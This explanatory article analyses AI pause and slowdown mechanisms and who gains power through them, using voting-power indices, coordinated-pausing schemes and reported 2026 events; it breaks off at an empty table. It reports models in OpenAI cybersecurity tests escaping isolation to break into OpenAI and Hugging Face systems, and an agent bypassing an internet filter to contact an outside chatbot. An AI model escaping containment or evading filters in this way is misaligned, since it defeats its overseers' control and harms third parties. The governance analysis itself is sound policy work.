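# AI pause mechanisms and the power each gives to those who control it

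## What is an AI pause mechanism, and what kinds are there?

An AI pause mechanism is an arrangement that lets someone halt a defined kind of AI development, either for a set time or until a condition is met. A slowdown, which people in the industry now often call pacing, limits the speed of development without halting it. Pauses and slowdowns usually apply to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Proposals range from a promise among company heads to a treaty with inspectors. They differ in who can start, prevent or end a halt, and who may keep working during it.

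Where a pause mechanism can act depends on how a company makes a frontier model. The main input is compute, the computing power of many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Much of it goes into research, in which staff, and increasingly the company's existing models, run experiments to find better methods. In the training run that follows, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the model performs well. After testing, the company may release the model and use chips for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Customers pay for inference, and the company uses that money to buy chips for the next round of research and training.

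A pause has different effects at each of these points. Restricting chips slows every later stage, including harmless uses. A cap on the size of training runs blocks bigger models but lets researchers keep improving their methods. A ban on release keeps a model from the public, but the company can still use it internally, for instance to do AI research. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final training run at about a tenth of the compute a company uses for research and development, based mainly on one estimate for a single company in a single year. If that figure is roughly right, a rule about final runs does not directly limit most research compute.

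### The 2023 letter and the quarrel over a word

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which had 27,565 signatories by early May, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not manage one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

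Sceptics criticised both parts of the request. Axios reported in *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) that Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was not sure there was "a single plug" to pull. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that only governments could stop every team from scaling up its models, and that governments set "a terrible precedent" when they halt technologies they don't understand.

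Later that year it turned out that even people who all thought AI might destroy the world could not agree on what a pause was. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, looked back on a debate among such people and sorted their positions into five:

- A Simple Pause is a fixed break like the letter's six months. The organisers could find nobody to argue for it.
- A Surgical Pause comes just before AI turns dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and lasts as long as the leader's head start allows. If China were two years behind, Alexander writes, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years.
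- A Regulatory Pause holds until governments have an agency able to vet new models. David Manheim, one of the debaters, had in mind something like the US Food and Drug Administration.
- A Total Stop appeals to those who expect AI systems to deceive any regulator, or to be too dangerous even to test.
- No Pause was the position of Nora Belrose, who expected a ban to push the work towards illegal labs and less careful countries.

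This classification is based on timing and purpose. The question of who would control a pause comes up mostly in passing, as when Alexander remarks that a single leading lab could in theory carry out a Surgical Pause without the help of any government or rival. Another debater, Matthew Barnett, worried that a pause might never end. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

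### Overhang

The most technical objection in that debate concerned overhang, the progress in chips and methods that accumulates during a pause. If governments banned training above some level for two years, chip makers would still produce faster and cheaper chips, and researchers would still find methods that need less compute for the same result. When the ban ended, every company could immediately train a much stronger model. Alexander worried that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, because engineers would have no chance to find the faults in the intermediate models.

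Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate by Ho et al. (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months as methods improve, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the compute needed would fall to an eighth after two years. Across the interval, it would fall to between roughly a third and a twenty-eighth, which is a very wide range to plan a policy around. Carlsmith adds that methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have less compute for experiments, but that AI systems that do AI research could speed up the improvement.

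Calero adds that after a short pause, capabilities "snap back" towards where they would have been, though not all the way, and that during this catch-up they rise faster than they would have without a pause. If the catch-up falls in the period when safety work does the most good, the pause has made matters slightly worse. A growing overhang also makes a pause harder to enforce while it is in force, because reaching the forbidden level costs less, so more groups can afford to try, and the gain from breaking the rule increases. Calero therefore prefers a slowly rising limit over a complete halt, and treats pausing and slowing as different degrees of the same mechanism.

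The objection is strongest against short pauses. Under a five-year limit, companies might want fewer chips, and since chip makers improve largely by producing in volume, hardware progress could slow. Calero raises this point too but doesn't claim to know how large the effect would be. Either way, whoever can end a long pause also chooses when companies can use the progress that has built up, and the companies with the most chips at that time stand to gain the most.

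### Why the subject came back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models, with reduced safeguards, when the models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

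A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted an international effort because, as experts told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, no company can credibly slow down alone without ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they "don't want a pause" but want to have the option.

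The US government also held up AI releases that summer, under few published rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials decided when these releases could resume, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself when to end the halt it had placed on its own training.

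### What is limited, by what lever, on whose authority

Calero's grid sorts pause proposals by what they limit and how. The four targets are deployment (release and inference), training, AI research and development, and compute infrastructure. Each can be limited by a cap, a tax or regulation. A cap is a hard limit on some quantity. A tax makes the activity more expensive and lets companies decide how much of it is still worth doing. Regulation is a broad category that covers prohibitions, licences, liability and disclosure requirements.

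The choice between a cap and a tax depends on how harm grows with capability. If catastrophe sets in suddenly past some level of capability, a cap works better because it controls the quantity directly. A government that wants no training run above 10^27 FLOP can forbid such runs, whereas it would have to guess how high a tax must be to deter them. If harm grows smoothly, as job losses might, a tax does less damage than a cap and raises money. A proposal can fall into several categories at once. Calero's combines a yearly cap on each company's research compute, a rising tax just below that cap, a separate ceiling on single training runs, and a tax on deploying highly capable models to slow job losses.

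The categories also overlap, so a law's label is a poor guide to how much it slows AI development. Licensing, a rule that nobody may train or release a model until an authority has approved it, counts as regulation. But the authority may demand a safety case, a documented argument that the next step is safe enough. If it sets the standard so high that nobody passes, licensing works as a cap.

The grid does not classify mechanisms by who controls them, though Calero notes that some central body would have to decide how much to slow development and when to end the slowdown, unless the rules contain automatic triggers. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, sorts proposals by target, incentive mechanism (roughly Calero's levers), the authority that enforces them, the auditor who checks compliance, and what that auditor may see.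 It also lists more targets than Calero does. One is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and another is to cap the risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors.

The two headings about auditors matter because only honest parties will follow a rule that nobody can check. An auditor might be a government agency, an independent body, a rival company's representative or a whistleblower. Access might mean reading what a company publishes, working inside the company with an employee's permissions, or measuring the data traffic between its chips. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment of what its models had done. OpenAI invited that audit, which makes it weaker than one a state can compel.

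Carlsmith draws the most useful distinction about authority, between restraint by one actor and collective restraint. A single developer can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It needs no one's permission to do either, and neither gives it power over its rivals. But a pause that burns a lead can last only until rivals catch up, and if the developer drops out, its rivals keep going. Collective restraint, through an agreement, a regulator or a treaty, is meant to fix this by restraining the rivals too. Carlsmith thinks the pressure to centralise power comes mostly from collective restraint, since somebody has to make sure that the others comply.

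How much force a pause requires depends on what the other parties want. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries, one of them yours. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have reason to rush too, because the risk is lower if you win. If the rival holds back, you may well prefer to hold back too, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and an agreement in this situation can be partly self-enforcing if the countries trust each other. The example assumes that both governments believe roughly these numbers. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other does, so restraining it requires coercion.

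The main families of mechanism fit into this scheme as follows.

| Family | What it limits | Lever | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Usually training or release | A cap that companies set themselves | The companies | All labs hold off training above GPT-4's level for six months |
| Licensing | Training or release of each new model | Regulation | A government agency | Manheim's agency on the model of the US drug regulator |
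| Compute cap | Training runs or research | Cap | Usually a government | Calero's yearly ceiling on each company's research compute |
| Kill switch | Chips or running systems | A technical cut-off | The keyholders | Chips that stop unless an outside party keeps renewing their permission |
| Treaty | Any stage | Any lever | Several states | The United States and China both agree to halt further progress |

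The kill switch fits the table least well because it is a technical means of stopping chips or systems, which a government could use to enforce a cap, a licence or a treaty. It has its own row because it gives power to a new group, the keyholders, whose consent is needed to use the switch or, in some designs, to leave it unused. A treaty provides authority for a pause but does not imply any particular way of carrying it out. The table's example follows a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, but states could also sign a treaty about taxes or inspections.

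The same pause can also belong in different rows, depending on who imposes it. The 2023 letter is the clearest example. It called for a six-month pause on training systems above GPT-4's level, to be carried out by either the labs or governments. If the labs do it themselves, a few company heads start the pause, any of them can undermine it by refusing, and each can resume at will. If governments impose it, officials decide when it begins, which companies it covers and when it ends, and a company that objects has to lobby or go to court. Training stops in both cases, but who gains power depends on who controls the pause. The signatories seem to have recognized this difficulty, since they wrote that decisions about such technology must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", but they still addressed their first request to those leaders.

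The newer proposals could also be enforced by different bodies. The AI Futures Project assumes that the US federal government will enforce its measures, but thinks that coordination between companies, or enforcement by individual US states, might be enough for some of them. It would prefer an international arrangement to any of these. Depending on the arrangement, an auditor checking the same data centre for the same violation could report to a company board, a state governor, the president or a foreign inspectorate.

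## How can one measure the power a mechanism gives its controllers?

Someone who can stop AI development doesn't necessarily control any AI. Carlsmith compares a regulator that approves each new step in AI development to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and can ground them but doesn't build them or own an airline. Manufacturers still compete with one another, and AI companies could too. Each would submit its safety case in confidence, keep its methods secret from its rivals, and proceed once the regulator approved.

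Carlsmith compares AI developers to drug companies, which also depend on constant experiments and which the Food and Drug Administration has not reduced to a single company. He uses the comparison to answer the policy writer Dean Ball, who seems to argue that restraint leads to centralised AI development because researchers have to build AI to learn how to make it safe.

Sometimes the same actor controls both the stop and the AI. A company that halts its own training controls both. So would a government that merged all frontier work into one national project, or a country that used overwhelming military power, perhaps with AI weapons, to impose a halt on everyone else. Carlsmith worries much more about national projects and military dominance than about domestic regulators.

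Rival countries find it harder to keep the power to stop AI separate from control of the AI, because nobody is neutral. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve its next model. The body's staff need to see secret methods to judge the safety case. If some staff members come from China, or secretly work for it, US officials will assume that China now has those methods. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing all their methods or by building AI together in one project, but then the people who decide whether to stop would also be close to controlling the AI.

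Carlsmith admits that the power to halt or permit AI development could be worrying in itself, but points out that governments already have this power over other new technologies. This is less reassuring for AI than for aircraft if AI matters as much as Carlsmith expects. An official who can hold back the leading company's next model for six months may decide which company or country ends up ahead.

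### Questions to put to any design

Two regulators that control no AI at all can still have very different amounts of power. Most of the difference comes down to these questions:

1. Who can start a pause, who can prevent one, and who can end one?
2. Does a fixed rule determine when to stop, or does somebody decide case by case?
3. Can the controllers aim the pause at a single company or country?
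4. Who is exempt?
5. Who sees the information on which the decision depends?
6. Can a company or country appeal, and to whom?
7. Does the pause lapse by itself?

Whether officials can single out a company depends largely on how much discretion they have. The AI Futures Project compares compute rules with risk limits. A compute rule requires every frontier company to spend at least a fixed share of its compute, such as 70%, on serving outside customers, which leaves less for research. A risk limit requires each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, below some figure, such as 1% per month. The project prefers risk limits if governments run them well, because companies would gain from being safer and not just slower. But it thinks a hostile government could abuse risk limits more easily. The compute share is the same for every company,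 and if an official takes a bribe to ignore a violation, others can still measure it, whereas nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

The project would therefore use several assessors and combine their estimates with the same weights for every company. Officials then couldn't rely on a friendly assessor for one company and a hostile one for another, but they could still choose the whole panel. The US government's holds on new models in the summer of 2026 gave officials even more discretion.

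Exemptions create discretion too, because someone has to decide what falls under them. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from some restrictions, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rules too complex or too easy to game. It expects regulators to have great trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, because most projects will mix the two. It therefore proposes making companies publish the results, and most of the code, from work done on the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors get for free.

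Safety researchers who want to withhold something from publication could appeal to outside auditors. This right of appeal is narrow because it covers what a company must publish, not whether it must halt. A company ordered to halt would want the order reviewed by a court, or at least by someone other than the official who issued it.

Auditors also gain power, because those with the same access as employees learn a company's methods and plans, which its rivals would pay a lot to know. To limit abuse in an international regime, Carlsmith suggests transparency requirements, splitting oversight among independent bodies, and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless someone renews it.

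### Counting swings

When a group decides by vote, mathematics can answer part of the first question. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a method in 1965, in an article criticising legislatures whose members cast different numbers of votes. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) quotes his definition of a legislator's power as "the number of different situations in which he is able to determine the outcome." The geneticist Lionel Penrose had published much the same idea in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, but researchers overlooked it for decades.

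The method starts by listing every possible coalition, meaning every set of members who might vote yes. A group of *n* members has 2^*n* coalitions, including the empty one. A coalition wins if it has enough votes to pass the proposal. A member's swings are the winning coalitions that would lose without that member. Banzhaf's index is the member's number of swings divided by 2^(*n*−1), the number of ways everyone else can vote. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), Banzhaf applied the method to US presidential elections and found that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen in another part of the country.

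This index doesn't distinguish the power to make something happen from the power to block it. The sociologist James Coleman separated them in a paper that appeared in 1971, after an earlier version from the research organisation RAND, Coleman (1968), *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*. As Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, sets them out, the formulas are:

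Power to initiate = swings ÷ losing coalitions

Power to prevent = swings ÷ winning coalitions

If all coalitions are equally likely, both are probabilities. The power to initiate is the chance that, when a proposal fails, a member could have passed it by voting for it. The power to prevent is the chance that, when a proposal passes, a member could have defeated it by voting against it. Coleman also measured the group's power to act, which is the share of all coalitions that win.

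Five keyholders with equal votes on halting AI training can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. The number of keys a halt requires determines which of these coalitions can impose it.

| Keys needed for a halt | Winning coalitions | Losing coalitions | Swings per keyholder | Power to initiate | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/31 |
| 2 | 26 | 6 | 4 | 4/6 | 4/26 |
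| 3 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6/16 | 6/16 |
| 4 | 6 | 26 | 4 | 4/26 | 4/6 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 1/31 | 1 |

If one key is enough, the only losing coalition is the empty one, so any keyholder can start a halt and one who objects has almost no power to prevent it. Coleman's example of such a rule is a fire alarm, which any member of a group can raise alone. If a halt takes all five keys, each keyholder can veto it but has hardly any power to start one. The same arithmetic applies to two-key switches for AI chips. If a halt takes three keys, a simple majority, the power to start it and the power to prevent it are equal.

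Banzhaf's index is 1/16 for both the one-key halt and the five-key halt, although these are opposites. People often rescale it so that all members' shares add up to one, which makes it even less informative because each keyholder then has a fifth of the power in every row of the table. Felsenthal and Machover show how misleading such shares can be. If a group of three that requires unanimity admits a fourth member but still requires only three votes, each original member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but their chance of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 3/8. Coleman's indices show why. The original members lose their vetoes, so their power to prevent action falls from 1 to 3/5, while their power to initiate it rises from 1/7 to 3/11.

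Another of Coleman's examples is closer to AI development without a pause. Any one of several farmers beside a stream can decide to pollute it, but collective action to stop the pollution would probably need a majority. Similarly, an AI developer can continue alone, but stopping all developers requires agreement.

Veto power is also much weaker than full control. Leech gives the example of the United States, which can block certain important decisions in the International Monetary Fund but can't necessarily get its own proposals through. And the more vetoes there are, the less the group can do. With five vetoes, only one coalition in 32 can act. Coleman concluded that the UN Security Council's original structure left it "nearly immobilized", and that its later enlargement further reduced its power to act.

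### Votes and power

Votes may also be unequal, as in *AI 2040*, a scenario of an internationally paced AI build-up. In an invented example, four developers vote on a halt in proportion to their compute. A has 40 votes, B has 35, C has 15 and D has 10, and a halt requires 51. Seven of the 16 possible coalitions win: A with B, A with C, any three developers, and all four together.

| Developer | Votes | Swings | Power to initiate | Power to prevent |
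|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 5/9 | 5/7 |
| B | 35 | 3 | 3/9 | 3/7 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 3/9 | 3/7 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/7 |

B has more than twice as many votes as C but exactly the same power. Either can reach 51 votes with A alone. Without A, the three smaller developers, B, C and D, must all join together to reach 51, and this is the only coalition in which D's votes matter.

The threshold can completely change how power is divided. If a halt requires two-thirds of the votes, or 67, it passes only if A and B both agree, and their votes are enough. C and D therefore have no power, even though they hold a quarter of the votes between them. Something similar happened on the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. In 1964 its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a measure needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, but no one of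 them could do so with only the smaller members' support, which came to 25 votes, so the three smaller members had no power, including the one with 21 votes.

Banzhaf reports that New York's highest court accepted this kind of reasoning when it ruled on two other weighted voting plans. It held that the test is a legislator's ability to affect whether a measure passes, not the number of votes the legislator has. The court required the county boards to produce computer analyses before it would judge their plans. The designers of a pause could run the same kind of analysis before they assign votes.

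### Renewing a pause or lifting it

Coleman's indices apply to any proposal, including one to end a pause, so their meaning for a pause depends on what the members are voting on. Suppose five officials control a pause and any decision needs four votes. If the pause lapses after 90 days unless they renew it, any two officials can end it by voting against renewal. If it continues until they vote to lift it, any two can keep it in place for as long as they like. Each official's power to prevent action is 4/6 under both rules, even though the rules let them block opposite outcomes.

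The difference between a pause that lapses unless renewed and one that continues until lifted is greatest when decisions must be unanimous. A single official can then end the first kind by refusing to renew it, or keep the second in place indefinitely by refusing to lift it. If five officials each voted by tossing a coin, the first kind would survive one vote in 32 and the second would survive 31 in 32. If only three of the five had to agree, either kind would survive half the time.

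In the weighted example, A and D together have 50 votes, one too few to renew a pause. But if a pause stands until 51 votes lift it, A and D can keep it in force against the wishes of B and C.

Whether a high threshold makes a pause mechanism more cautious therefore depends on whether the vote is to renew the pause or to lift it. People who share Matthew Barnett's worry that a pause might never end should want one that expires unless renewed, preferably with a high threshold for renewal. Those who fear that commercial pressure will end a pause too early should want a high threshold for lifting it. Whoever sets the agenda also gains power, because a chair who refuses to hold a vote ends a pause that needs renewal and prolongs one that stands until lifted.

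### What voting power leaves out

All these figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Leech defends this as describing members' rights, since each may vote either way, rather than how they behave. Banzhaf also says his method measures only the power inherent in the rules. Mika Widgrén of the Turku School of Economics describes a rival group of researchers who start from the voters' preferences and the exact procedure. For a pause, preferences may matter more than the voting rule. A company that is far ahead and one that is far behind will probably disagree about a freeze at present levels, however many votes they have.

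Members may also vote together. Suppose that three of five keyholders are enough for a halt, and that two of the five always follow the same government. The pair acts as one member with two votes, and its power both to initiate and to prevent is 6/8. The power of each of the other three drops from 6/16 to 2/8. If the government can dismiss three of the keyholders, it can in effect decide the vote alone. Who appoints the keyholders therefore matters a great deal, but the indices reflect this only if whoever calculates them already knows who follows whom.

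Discretion can also affect a vote by giving members something to bargain over. Coleman assumed that members decide on an action whose consequences they can't bargain over. He rejected an older index, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, because it treats winning as a prize that the winners divide. He allowed for exceptions, such as party conventions, where the delegations that back the winning candidate can share out the offices. A body that can grant exemptions from a pause seems to be a similar case, since a member could offer to support the pause in return for permission to keep working. An official who defines which models count as frontier models may also determine the outcome before anyone votes.

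Keyholders also depend on what others tell them. If only one auditor can see inside a data centre, that auditor may have more influence over a halt than anyone with a vote. The ability to threaten force also matters. Carlsmith thinks that if a country in an international agreement expels the inspectors and rebuilds its data centres, the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes may be needed as a last resort. A small country can have the same vote as a large one but be unable to make such a threat.

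Companies can also gain market power from a pause they had no vote on. If the pause freezes every developer at its present level, the leader keeps its lead, whereas a single limit for all developers lets the others catch up to that limit. Even the AI Futures Project's compute rule, which applies equal percentages, would affect companies differently. A company with many customers could earn money from the 70% of its compute that it must use to serve them, while one with few customers might have to leave chips idle and would have less money to buy new ones when the pause ended.

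## Who gains power when companies pause by themselves or by agreement?

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the months after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it first stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and set aside its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

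Neither company gained any power over the other, so a halt of this kind concentrates power less than any other pause. It also binds the company least, because the company can change its mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach given levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

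Anthropic may rarely have a lead big enough to trigger the policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US frontier labs are seldom more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary.

In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that staff had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, and that the company would extend the delay if it still wasn't satisfied in January. Google kept releasing models, including four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom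 Bunker's count.

A company that pauses only its releases may even gain power. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (also called xAI) makes the Grok models, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. A company that did only this would keep developing its next model, and outsiders would know less about its progress.

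### One failed test stops everyone

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out how developers could stop together. The scheme of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, has five steps:

1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models.
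3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that stopped them.

Members of the scheme would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and withhold related research. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so members would have to keep their frontier models closed.

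Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run this, and control over the pause moves further from the developers with each.

| Version | Who can start a pause | Who checks compliance | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The outside tester who fails a model | The other developers | The developers together |
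| Mutual auditor | The auditor who fails a model | The same auditor | The same auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor who fails a model, under a law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In the voluntary version, a developer that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions, but they think this one is the easiest to achieve because it is close to what companies already do.

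The pausing agreement is a contract with penalties, so a rich company can break it and pay. As with Coleman's fire alarm, a single failed test stops everyone. Ending the pause is harder to arrange. Suppose four developers have signed and one of their models fails. Alaga and Schuett expect the other three to want to resume first. If three votes are enough to resume, they can overrule the company that has seen the danger firsthand. If the vote must be unanimous, that company decides when its rivals may resume.

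A mutual auditor, hired by all the developers, avoids this problem by taking the decision away from them. Alaga and Schuett find this version particularly promising because it seems useful and achievable. They admit that developers may not want to give one auditor so much power, especially if its decisions rest on subjective judgement, because a pause could cost them billions of dollars. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation able to do the job, ARC Evals (now METR). An auditor with no competitor is also hard to dismiss, though that may be an advantage if developers would otherwise shop around for a lenient one.

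Only the fourth version gives an elected government a part in the decision, and Alaga and Schuett think it should eventually become law.

Companies could abuse any of these arrangements. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors. Alaga and Schuett would guard against this with transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a dangerous result would probably take several teams, any of which might report it. If different developers used different auditors, a lagging developer might also want to trigger a pause to catch up.

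Who gains power also depends on which models count as "similar", a question the paper leaves for later research. It lists architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. A narrow definition would let a weaker competitor continue until its models came close to the one that failed, while a broad definition would stop it at once.

Nobody has tried the scheme, and Alaga and Schuett say their case for its benefits rests mainly on plausibility. Each company chose its own response to OpenAI's discovery, but if the leading developers had signed such an agreement before July 2026, the discovery might have halted training at Anthropic and Google too.

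### Pacing

The 2026 proposals are more modest. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July statement, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). It called on the US government to act, so it gave neither the companies nor the signatories any new power to stop work.

Employees do have some influence of their own, because they can resign and choose where to work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton resigned late that summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in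 the practice. This could spread restraint without any agreement, but only while companies compete for the same people.

Amodei had made his main proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI progress was speeding up because models increasingly helped to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He defined pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe, not as halting training or technical progress.

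Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order.

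The second step would give the companies power over one another. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei himself doesn't think self-regulation is enough, and in his November essay he outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

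Anthropic has begun to follow the speed limit voluntarily. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 360 and 540 days. These are upper limits on the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

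Six employees of the evaluator METR arrived at Anthropic in October and now have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticise those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

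Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR, which Anthropic chose for the job, can publish but cannot start or end a pause. Clubic adds that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially independent of it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

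METR's influence therefore comes from what it makes public. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Legislators who want a speed limit can now use a figure like that instead of relying on the company's own claims.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. The controls, auditor and committee each apply to a single company, so they don't make one company stop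 when another's model proves dangerous. The accord is voluntary, but officials had already held up Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases that summer, so the companies may feel pressure to do what the overseer wants.

### A follower six months behind

Smaller companies say that a general slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools and is backed by the United Arab Emirates. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says that in an industry-wide freeze, the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, thinks a private slowdown would favour the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former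 member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller companies would have to sell themselves to a leader or go out of business.

Bellamy and Frosst have a stake in this argument, as Amodei does in his. Whether they are right depends on how the pause is designed. Suppose a pause lasts a year, and we measure progress in months of work at the usual pace, with the follower at 0 today and the leader at 6.

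| Design | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
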